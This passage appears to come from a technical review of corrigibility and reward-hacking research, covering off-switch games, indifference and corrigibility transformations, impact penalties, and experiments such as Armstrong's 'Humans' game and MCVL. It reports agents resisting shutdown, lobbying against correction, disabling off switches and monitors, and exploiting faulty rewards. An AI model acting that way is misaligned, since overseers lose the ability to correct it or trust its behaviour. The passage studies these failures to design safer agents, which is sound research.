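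According to the argument about fully updated deference, a robot that defers because the person knows something it does not will defer less as it learns, even without a programming error of this kind. In the repair example, once the robot is 99 per cent sure that a repair is good, asking is worthwhile only if the designer errs less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot's incentive to wait shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does. They also acknowledge that their robot can learn about the person's utility only from the off switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

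A robot may remain uncertain about a person's goal after learning all it can from them, but this uncertainty will not necessarily make it defer. Someone who boils water may want tea or coffee, and if boiling water is the only sensible first step for both, the robot cannot learn which they want by watching them do it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this for two goals. If every best action for the true goal is also a best action for the other, then seeing one of those actions cannot make the robot certain of the true goal, even if the person never errs. The robot has a reason to wait only if the person can reduce its uncertainty. If it expects no further useful evidence from people, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

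Whether this is a fault depends on how well the robot has learned. If its prior beliefs and its rule for interpreting people are correct, deferring by that stage would mostly add human mistakes. But designers want an off switch partly in case either is wrong. A robot with a bad rule may settle on the wrong reward and interpret every attempt to stop it as a human error. It then resists correction much as an agent with a fixed, misspecified reward function does. Initial uncertainty still gives designers a chance to notice and replace a bad rule before the robot becomes confident.

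### Accepting correction without being uncertain

Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition in which a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. Uncertainty is one way to make an agent corrigible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists two others. Designers can make the agent behave as if no correction will come, like the TI-ignoring agent, or adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to correction.

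In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman takes the second route. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars per step, with a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually decide against petrol cars and press a button, after which each new petrol car reduces the agent's reward by 2. The agent can instead build nine cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without any correction to its reward, it lobbies for delay, and with enough influence it prevents the press for the whole life of the factory.

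The designers could try to remove this incentive by changing the payments. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars earned exactly 2 after the press, but at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the right figure before starting the agent, because if they chose it at the time of the press, the agent would lobby them about it.

Holtman instead has the agent calculate the balance at the moment of the press. It receives a single payment of

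$$f_c = V(\text{normal reward continues})-V(\text{new reward applies}),$$

where each $V$ is the total discounted reward that an agent would earn from then on under that function. If the factory ran for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, petrol cars would be worth 20 per step, or 200 in total, and electric cars 10 per step, or 100. The payment would then be 100, so the agent gets 200 whether or not people press the button. In the simulations with this payment, the agent did no lobbying however much influence it had, and it switched to electric cars after the press.

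An indifferent agent might discard its shutdown behaviour because it gains nothing from keeping it. Soares and colleagues found that the designs they examined did not ensure that successor agents would obey shutdown commands. Holtman proves that his design, with a further correction term, is corrigible in a large class of worlds. He also proves that it gives the agent an incentive to protect the important parts of the shutdown mechanism. The proof assumes that the agent's sensors report accurately, so it does not cover tampering with observations.

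The class of worlds excludes those that put strong enough pressure on the agent. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its correction payment. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it holds out until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty may devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely accidents, and an attacker can extort cars from it by threatening to change the function.

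The compensatory reward also does not cancel incentives unrelated to the new reward. If disabling the button raises car production by 1 per cent, the agent has a reason to disable it, just as Carey's robot avoids shutdown when the detour brings a small benefit. The designers must therefore build the button so that interfering with it reduces the agent's reward.

### The corrigibility transformation

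Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse correction. Every action now has two parts, an ordinary action $a$ and a choice $i$, which is 0 if the agent rejects any update to its goal and 1 if it accepts. Let $Q(s,a_0)$ be the total reward that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and rejected updates. The new reward is

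$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf 1(i=1),$$

where δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. It still takes account of the future, because $Q$ is a prediction of later rewards, but it gains nothing from keeping its goal.

Suppose a task is worth 10 and an operator is about to stop the agent. Unplugging the off switch first would cost 1. With δ at 0.5, the agent's options have these values:

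| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and agree to stop | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and agree to stop | 9 | 9.5 |

An agent with the original goal refuses to stop, and would unplug the switch if it could not refuse. The transformed goal removes its reason to unplug the switch, because outcomes are already calculated as if the agent could refuse without penalty. The bonus then makes the agent accept the stop.

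Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. If the world also treats agents with different goals alike, the agent performs as well by its original goal as an untransformed agent would until the first update arrives. No other corrigible goal does better by that standard. A forecast of the agent's ordinary behaviour therefore still holds. Any misspecification in the original goal also remains, because the agent accepts corrections from people but has no reason to look for them itself.

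The agent also has no incentive to change its own goal, because it receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. An extended version of the transformation penalises creating other agents that resist correction, but this works only if the designers know which actions create such agents. The guarantees cover only updates through channels the designers have designated. A weakness shared with Holtman's design is that the transformed agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking an update if it loses no reward by doing so.

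Hudson tested the idea in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a goal, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel, and a button could disable each. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown about 90 per cent of the time, which is as often as the tile triggered one. Agents trained in the standard way did so in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. Other agents could not refuse a shutdown, and most of these learned to disable the designated tile instead. In the second gridworld, picking certain fruit triggered a change of goal. Agents that could not refuse the change learned to avoid that fruit, while the transformed agents picked it and accepted the change in at least 95 per cent of runs.

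A third test used three language models, which Hudson instructed to cheat on programming tasks while another model monitored their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when given a prompt based on the transformation. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result shows that they followed this instruction. It provides little evidence on whether training on the transformed reward would make a language model corrigible.

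### When correction comes too late

An agent that accepts correction may already have done damage that correction cannot undo, as when the rock-collecting agent pushes the diamond into a corner. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. Its designers do not know which mistakes they will have to correct, so Turner and colleagues try to keep the robot able to pursue many different goals.

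Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under it after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent compares this with what it could earn after doing nothing for a step, written ∅, and maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

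The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose that two auxiliary functions are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and that pushing a box into a corner reduces one of them to 4. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces this by 0.4 per cent, a two-step detour lowers it by less than 0.01. The agent therefore goes around the box, as long as the detour barely changes the auxiliary values.

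The auxiliary functions need not include the intended reward. Breaking equipment reduces the agent's ability to do many things, so it tends to lower the reward the agent could earn even under random functions. In one of the gridworld tests, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect. The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that escapes shutdown increases its ability to earn every kind of reward. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could resist correction without a penalty.

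The simplest version of the method still failed a test in which the agent had two steps to disable an off switch. For example, an auxiliary function might give a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Its value is 250 if the agent disables the switch at the first step and 249 if the agent does nothing for one step and then disables it, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. Turner and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate several steps ahead, so that it compares staying on with being shut down.

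Designers also have to choose λ. In the gridworlds, any value above 1 stopped the agent from finishing its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent could then earn no more auxiliary reward. Values that were too small allowed side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Some of these outcomes can still happen within that limit, and even one may be too many if it is irreversible.

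## Experiments in which the agent corrects or protects its reward alone

An agent with nobody to consult can still check its reward function against trusted data, which are examples known to be free of reward hacking. Researchers have tried two opposite uses of such data in small environments. In one experiment, the agent uses trusted examples to find a fault in its reward function and then changes the function. In another, the agent forms its values from trusted examples and then refuses to learn from experience that would change them.

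### A game about saving people

Stuart Armstrong built the first experiment around a simple video game called "Humans". People fleeing danger enter from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they die. One key makes the rightmost person drill through the obstacle ahead. Another makes that person explode, which clears some obstacles but kills the person and anyone nearby. A large yellow frowny face then appears so that a human player knows this was a mistake. The intended reward is the number of people saved, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue.

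The agent has to learn the reward from examples. A human plays several levels well, and labels mark each moment when someone is saved. A reward model, a program that predicts reward, trains on the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue. Its accuracy on examples held back from training was close to perfect.

The model had mostly learned to recognise the growing bar. Armstrong checked this with edited frames. The model seldom registered a reward when a person walked off safely but the bar stayed still, and it registered one far more often when the bar grew with nobody saved. Rescues and bar growth always happen together in the demonstrations, so ordinary validation could not expose the error.

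Armstrong had added a frowny face to discourage explosions, but the face covered the score bar with a big patch of yellow, and the reward model responded to that more strongly than to a real rescue. An agent trained on this proxy therefore learned to blow people up one after another.

### Finding the fault and relearning the reward

The agent looks for a fault by comparing the events that score highest under its proxy with the rewarded events in the demonstrations. Armstrong trained a classifier on four sets of roughly 400 images each, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent's own play for each of two groups of levels, 0–9 and 10–19. The classifier separated the agent's events from the demonstrated ones in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the two groups of levels. The agent's idea of a good outcome therefore differed from the demonstrator's by more than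 the two groups of levels differed from each other.

That difference doesn't prove a fault. The agent might have found a new way to save people, as Armstrong acknowledges, or something irrelevant might have changed in the images. The agent could now show a person both kinds of event and ask whether both deserve a reward, but Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get without help.

The agent trains a second reward model on the original demonstrations, adding its own high-scoring states as examples of low reward. This second model estimates what the reward would be if the first proxy were wrong. An agent trained on it presses the drill key constantly, which is nearly the best way to play. The classifier can no longer easily separate this agent's high-scoring events from the demonstrations.

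The relabelling step treats unfamiliar high-scoring states as errors, although the classifier did not establish whether they were errors or improvements. Suppose the agent had discovered a rescue method that no demonstrator ever used. Its high-scoring states would look just as unfamiliar, so the procedure would mark them as low and the agent would go back to drilling. The second comparison would succeed even though the agent had lost an improvement, because it only tests whether the agent's rewarded events resemble the demonstrator's.

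### Five ways to combine the two rewards

Since the agent doesn't know which reward model is right, Armstrong had it plan with both. He tried two worst-case rules, one that counts the lower of the two rewards at each state and one that counts the lower over a whole episode. He also tried three weighted averages, after normalising the rewards to comparable scales.

To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose that exploding everyone earns the maximum of 1 under the old reward and 0 under the new one. Saving everyone earns 1 under the new reward but only 0.1 under the old one, because the old reward responds less to rescues than to frowny faces.

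| Rule | Explode everyone | Save everyone | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reward at each state | 0 | 0.10 | Near-optimal play |
| Lower reward over the episode | 0 | 0.10 | Near-optimal play |
| Average, new reward counts double | 0.33 | 0.70 | Almost as good |
| Average, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | In between, with unstable training |
| Average, old reward counts double | 0.67 | 0.40 | Disastrous |

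With equal weights, saving everyone and exploding everyone score nearly the same in this illustration, which would explain the unstable training. Armstrong likewise attributes the large variation between runs to tension between the two strategies.

A designer who knew in advance which reward was faulty could choose good weights, but would then have little need for the old reward. The worst-case rules need no weights, and they worked for the same reason that the cautious robot in Lavaland avoided lava. They also have the same drawback, since the agent would have avoided real improvements that looked unfamiliar.

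### Better behaviour from the same wrong concept

A reader reran the experiment with a modified copy of Armstrong's code and posted the results as a comment. When the score bar grew but nobody was saved, the original reward model's response was 0.578 and the corrected model's was 0.597. When a person was saved but the bar stayed frozen, both responses were close to 0. Varying the number of low-reward examples from zero to 720, the number in the original experiment, made no real difference. The corrected model had stopped rewarding explosions but still seemed to reward growth in the score bar rather than rescues.

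The reader attributes this to the low-reward examples all coming from actual play, where nobody is ever saved without the bar moving. Such examples can remove a particular hack, but they can't teach the model what a rescue is. The reader therefore took frames of real rescues, redrew them with the bar frozen, and labelled them as rewarding. As few as 40 of these counterfactual examples raised the response to frozen-bar rescues above 0. They also cut the response to a growing bar with no rescue from 0.516 to 0.191, although nobody had labelled any such frame as unrewarding. The reader measured this on held-out levels.

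This comment reports one person's unreviewed result and does not measure the spread between training runs. The two starting figures, 0.578 and 0.516, differ by about 0.06, so a difference of 0.02 probably means little, but the fall to 0.191 looks too large to dismiss in the same way. The result also agrees with Armstrong's own test of the first reward model, and the code is public, so others can check it. It is reasonable evidence that good play in this game can coexist with a wrong concept of the reward. The reader's explanation of why this happens is still a conjecture, offered as a bet.

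The counterfactual examples also required someone who already knew the bar was misleading. Armstrong had deliberately avoided such help, since his methods do not tell the agent which features matter. Without that help, any new event that made the bar grow could still mislead the agent.

In a later essay, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) divides the general problem into three parts. The AI must recognise that it has left familiar conditions in a way that matters for its values, work out which features to rely on there, and reach a good decision, which it then criticises and improves, partly with outside feedback. The classifier addresses the first part and the cautious planning the third. The replication suggests that the demonstration made little progress on the second.

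Armstrong also warns that algorithms can solve benchmarks through incomplete shortcuts. A classifier trained only on photographs of wolves in snow may label any animal on a light background as a wolf. More training photographs can fix that mistake without helping the classifier handle unfamiliar conditions. Penalising explosions is a similar shortcut, because it restores the right play in this game but does not resolve the confusion between rescue and the score bar.

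### Checking an experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) starts from current-reward evaluation, in which an agent judges any change by its present reward function. The ideal agent in the theory chooses its next reward function directly, but an ordinary learning agent's values shift a little each time it trains on new experience. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) therefore treats every new experience as a proposed modification.

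The method works with agents that store their experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Each entry is a transition, which records a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The agent learns two functions from these entries. A reward model $R_\psi(s,a)$ predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ predicts the total discounted reward from that point on. Together they score a simulated run of $n$ steps:

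$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

When a new transition arrives, the agent compares the reward it received with the reward its model predicted. If they nearly agree, it stores the transition without further checks, to save computation. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same fixed number of updates (5,000 in the standard gridworld setting), one on the existing buffer and the other on the buffer plus the new transition. The agent then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the formula above, keeping both learned functions as they were before the forecast. It stores the transition only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

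One of the test tasks, Box Moving, shows why this can stop a hack. The agent gets +1 for moving a box up and −1 for moving it down, and a cell at the bottom gives a spurious +5. Suppose the agent hacks the reward by alternating between this cell and a step that moves the box down. It gets 5 and then −1, an average of 2 per step, while useful work averages 0.5, so the copy that learns about the cell will adopt the hack. But if the frozen reward model was never trained on the bonus and predicts 0 for that cell, it scores the hack at −0.5 per step. The policy trained without the transition scores higher, so the agent discards the transition.

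Each part of this comparison mattered. In early trials, Opryshko and colleagues forecast only the policy that learned from the new transition and compared it with the current policy, but the forecast policy sometimes did better just because it had trained for longer. They also compared policies before and after a single update, which did not reliably prevent hacking. A single update rarely changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour does change, its reward model and value function already score the hack highly.

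MCVL doesn't change how the agent explores. The agent may still press the wrong button, but it doesn't learn to press it again. The method therefore protects only when a first attempt does no lasting damage.

### The 2ε guarantee

The formal guarantee assumes that the agent's score for each forecast policy differs from that policy's true return, measured by the intended reward, by at most ε. Write $J_{R^*}$ for the true return, $\tilde\pi^+$ for the policy trained with the new transition and $\tilde\pi^0$ for the one trained without it. MCVL then rejects the transition whenever

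$$J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^+) < J_{R^*}(\tilde\pi^0)-2\varepsilon.$$

The factor of 2 appears because each of the two scores can be wrong by up to ε. Suppose ε is 1 and the true return is 10 without the transition and 7 with it. The agent scores the first policy at 9 or more and the second at 8 or less, so it must reject the transition. If the transition lowered the return only from 10 to 9, the errors could reverse the order and the agent might accept it. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a transition that would improve the true return by more than 2ε.

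Opryshko and colleagues also bound ε itself. If the reward model is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and the value function by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, and the simulations are exact, then

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q.$$

The gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and $n$ = 30. If the reward errors never exceed 0.05 and the value errors never exceed 2, ε is at most about 1.2, and the agent is certain to reject any transition that lowers the return by more than about 2.4. This guarantee is useful because returns can range from −20 to 20 when rewards are between −1 and 1. But $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest reward error in any state, so if the reward model is wrong by 1 at a single state, the threshold rises to about 32 and the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

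Designers cannot measure ε either, because that would require comparing the agent's scores with the intended reward, which they don't have as a formula. Successful filtering should help keep ε small by keeping hacks out of the data that trains the two functions. Opryshko and colleagues expect the practical threshold to be tighter than 2ε, because the same frozen functions score both policies and many of the errors cancel. But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so small permitted losses could add up over the thousands of decisions an agent makes.

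### Seven tasks

The researchers tested MCVL in four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, each of which contains a known way to earn undeserved reward.

| Task | Source of undeserved reward | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that pays +5 but draws the agent into moving the box down | A version without the cell |
| Absent Supervisor | A short cut that the reward punishes only while a supervisor is present | A version in which the supervisor is always present |
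| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | A garden without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 | A version without the switch |
| Reacher, a robot arm | A one-time +50 for holding the tip in a small region for 15 steps | Random movement |
| Ant, a walking robot | A faulty sensor that pays for hitting the ground hard at speed | Random movement |
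| HalfCheetah, a running robot | A faulty sensor that pays for dipping the front tip at speed | Random movement |

They compared MCVL with three other agents and trained each of the four ten times on every task. The first used the same learning algorithm without the check. The second, the "Oracle", trained on the intended reward. The third stopped learning after training on the trusted data.

The unprotected agents learned the hacks. MCVL's final performance, measured by the intended reward, was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks. Its average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower, perhaps because it rejected some legitimate transitions, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the robot tasks, the agent that stopped learning did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL was still learning while it filtered its experience.

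A variant of Box Moving tests whether the agent rejects every surprising reward. It puts the +5 reward in the top cell, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL accepted every transition in this variant and learned the best policy. An agent that discarded every transition with a surprising reward failed to learn the best policy in the original task.

In the tomato task, MCVL avoided the bucket only when its simulations used a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. If the model had instead reproduced what the agent sees, every tomato would have looked watered to a simulated agent under the bucket, and the frozen reward model would have given a high reward. The researchers supplied the accurate model, and they compare the agent to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The result supports rewarding the modelled state of the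 world, but the experiment did not address the harder problem of learning such a model from observations that a bucket, or more generally a delusion box, can falsify.

In all the main experiments, the agent scored its forecasts using the environment's true dynamics. Opryshko and colleagues replaced these with a learned model only in Box Moving, training it on 50 episodes of random exploration. MCVL performed just as well with the learned model, but Box Moving is the simplest of the seven tasks.

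### How much the check contributes

The forecasting step may not be the cause of the agent's good final performance, because the agent might do as well with a reward model that it learned from trusted data and never changed. Opryshko and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model after the initial training and using it to supply the rewards while the agent learned from every transition. This simpler agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks.

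The clearest exception is Absent Supervisor, where the frozen model did not accurately capture the intended reward. Nine of the simpler agent's ten runs ended worse than the Oracle's worst run, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. The simpler agent also failed in the tomato garden, but the researchers consider that comparison unfair because only MCVL had the accurate world model. In one run of the Ant task, the simpler agent exploited errors in its frozen reward model until its predicted return far exceeded anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

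Only one of the seven tasks clearly shows that the forecasting check was necessary. In most of the others, the agent was protected because it learned a reward from clean data and did not update it on corrupted rewards. The check may matter more where a small set of trusted examples cannot capture the intended reward, as Opryshko and colleagues expect, but they have not yet tested it in such a setting beyond these small tasks.

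They also compared MCVL with a common defence that penalises an agent for straying from a trusted policy. The penalty has to be strong enough to rule out the hack but weak enough to allow real improvement. For each gridworld, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank the Oracle's policy above both the hacking policy and the trusted one. In Rocks and Diamonds no such strength existed in any of the ten runs, and in the tomato garden at most 30 per cent of runs had one. In Absent Supervisor, 40 to 100 per cent of runs had one, depending mainly on how the researchers turned each agent's learned values into a policy. These figures come from ranking finished policies, so they don't show what an agent trained with a penalty would learn.

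### Where the check fails

MCVL needs clean, trusted data to prevent reward hacking, but a small amount was enough in Box Moving. With no initial training on such data, the agent hacked just as the unprotected agent did. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 training steps in the safe version, and all of them did after 300, even though most had not yet learned the best policy there.

Getting clean data may be the difficult part. The researchers built a safe version of each gridworld by removing the source of the hack, which is easy if they know what it is. A designer of the tomato garden who didn't know about the bucket couldn't remove it on purpose. Random movement produced clean data for the robots because they were very unlikely to trigger the faults by chance. Opryshko and colleagues mention human demonstrations, simpler tasks and filtered data as alternatives, but didn't test them in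 these experiments.

Small changes between the safe version and the real task also weakened the check. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, which changed only what the agent saw, MCVL became less consistent at detecting hacks. The same happened when they removed two walls, which opened a new path to the goal. The agent found a better route that avoided the punishment cell, but it also let more harmful transitions through. A designer would have had little reason to expect this from either change.

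Some failures in early trials came from the forecasts. If the simulated runs were too short, a policy that stayed put and hacked its reward could score higher than one that had to cross low-reward states to reach something better. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent could not remove a rock once it had pushed it into the goal area, so both forecasts from that position looked the same. The researchers fixed this by starting every comparison from the beginning of the task, which makes the check work again, but the agent still cannot remove the rock. The method also requires substantial extra computation, and training on the robot tasks took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long.

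MCVL also preserves errors already in the trusted rewards. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. If MCVL's reward model has learned from its initial data to reward hitting such blocks as an end in itself, rather than as a means to finishing the race, then a policy of circling scores well under that model and passes the check.

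### What happens if the two methods swap problems

MCVL would not have prevented the explosions in "Humans", where the reward comes from a learned reward model that gives frowny faces a high score from the start. The agent would receive the reward its model predicted, so no discrepancy would trigger the check. Running the check anyway wouldn't help, because a policy of exploding people scores well under the frozen model.

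Armstrong's method would probably do well in Box Moving. States where the agent sits on the bottom cell collecting +5 look unlike anything in the safe version, so the method would mark them as low. But it would also mark down the harmless bonus in the top cell, which MCVL accepted. The method would also be vulnerable to a good enough illusion, because the classifier compares only what the agent observes. If an agent could feed itself frames copied from the demonstrations, its high-scoring states would look exactly like trusted ones.

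MCVL handles new methods of achieving what it already values better. If its world model can predict that a sprinkler really waters every tomato, the agent would learn to use the sprinkler because doing so would raise its score. However, MCVL cannot detect when the values themselves should change. Suppose the designers of Box Moving decided that the bottom cell now mattered more than the box and added the +5 on purpose. The agent would receive the same transition as before and reject it for the same reason, much as the chess agent refused to install the reward function its designers intended.

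The two designs also differ in what designers can predict. An MCVL agent should stay close to the values in its trusted data, but it stores those values in neural networks, and the ten-supervisor test shows that the networks' scores can change when only the appearance of the task changes. Designers can expect Armstrong's agent to return to something like the demonstrated behaviour after a correction. Its behaviour before the correction depends on when it runs the comparison, and how it weights the two rewards can affect what it does afterwards.

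Both agents lack evidence of what the designers intended. Images of an explosion do not show whether the designers approve of it, and a reward of 5 does not show whether they meant to give it. Armstrong similarly argues that extending values to new situations involves moral choices that no amount of observation can settle on its own. A person could supply that judgement at once by comparing two runs of the game, one with rescues and one with explosions.

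## Experiments in which human preferences guide the repair

Comparing two runs takes less effort than editing a reward function by hand and training again, which is how even specialists usually work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving were asked how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

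### Editing by hand

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people, most of them graduate students who knew reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

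A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have worked with any of the available algorithms. Nearly all participants wrote a more complicated function, and 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both hungry and thirsty, but the best policy under this function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants rated how good each state was by itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

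When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted functions worked, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. This fits the assumption in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design that a reward function is good evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind.

Trial and error can also overfit a reward function to one training set-up. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, their ranking under one discount factor barely predicted their ranking under another. The study covers one toy task and an hour's work, so it can't establish an error rate for real projects, where designers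 have more time but harder tasks.

### Adding a correction to the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which lets a person correct a reward function without reading or editing it. The person supplies a proxy reward and then says which of two runs is better. The method also needs a reference policy, which might come from a few demonstrations, simple rules or an older system.

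Each round has four steps. The procedure trains a policy on the current reward function, then records runs of that policy and of the reference policy. The person compares runs from one with runs from the other. Finally, the procedure fits a correction $g$ to all the comparisons so far and uses the corrected reward in the next round:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

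The correction applies to transitions, so it can change the reward for a single step from state $s$ to state $s'$ without changing the others. A neural network represents the correction, which starts at zero for every transition.

To learn from comparisons, the procedure needs a model of how people choose. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their total rewards:

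$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}}.$$

A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. The standard method adjusts the reward until this formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

### Why it lowers rewards instead of raising them

Several corrections to the proxy reward can explain the same human choice. Suppose a gardening agent has time for only one of three plans. It can water the left bed of three tomatoes, water the right bed of six, or stand on a cell that makes every tomato look watered. The proxy reward for these plans is 3, 6 and 20, respectively. The reference policy waters the left bed, and a person prefers that to standing on the cell.

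The procedure could account for this preference by raising the reward for the left bed from 3 to 21. The agent would then copy the reference policy and water three tomatoes. The procedure could also lower the reward for the trick from 20 to 2. The right bed would then score highest, and the agent would water six tomatoes even though nobody has demonstrated how. This second correction keeps the proxy's accurate information about the right bed.

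Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their training objective to favour the second kind of correction. Write $\tau^+$ for the run the person preferred, $\tau^-$ for the other, and $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a run. The procedure minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2+g(\tau^-)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big].$$

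The first term is small when the corrected reward predicts the person's choices. The second covers pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly and penalises any change to either run's reward. The third covers pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It penalises changes only to the preferred run's reward, so lowering the other run's reward fixes the ranking with the least penalty.

This works best if the proxy is optimistic, meaning that its errors overestimate the reward. In a constructed example with $n$ possible actions, PBRR needs only one comparison to find the best action, whereas a method that compares actions at random needs $n/2$ on average. But the example favours PBRR, because the proxy already ranks the best action second.

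Favouring small changes can also keep the agent from finding a good plan. Suppose there is also a far bed with eight tomatoes, and the proxy scores it at 1. After the first correction, the agent waters the right bed. The person prefers this to watering the left bed, and the proxy now ranks the two the same way. The comparison therefore gives no reason to change the proxy further, and the agent never tries the far bed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure. To reduce the risk, they weaken both penalties as the proxy's ranking matches more of the collected preferences.

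### What the theorems cover

A variant of PBRR has a theoretical bound on regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds by not using the best policy from the start. The bound assumes that the intended return of a run is a linear function of known features, and it grows roughly with $\sqrt T$. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the bound, so the bound on average loss per round shrinks. An earlier method for learning from preferences has the same guarantee up to a constant factor.

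This variant checks whether comparing the current policy with the reference policy would still be informative enough. If not, it compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those two policies is intractable when a neural network represents the reward, so the main experiments omit the check, and the regret bound does not apply to them.

A second theorem covers the version without the check. If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the intended reward. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of runs and never make a mistake, but the simulated people in the experiments sometimes do. The guarantee is also only as good as the reference policy, so in the garden, an agent that waters three tomatoes would satisfy it.

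### Four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on an existing set of reward-hacking benchmarks.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent keeps them strict when infections are low | Imitates strategies that governments used | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
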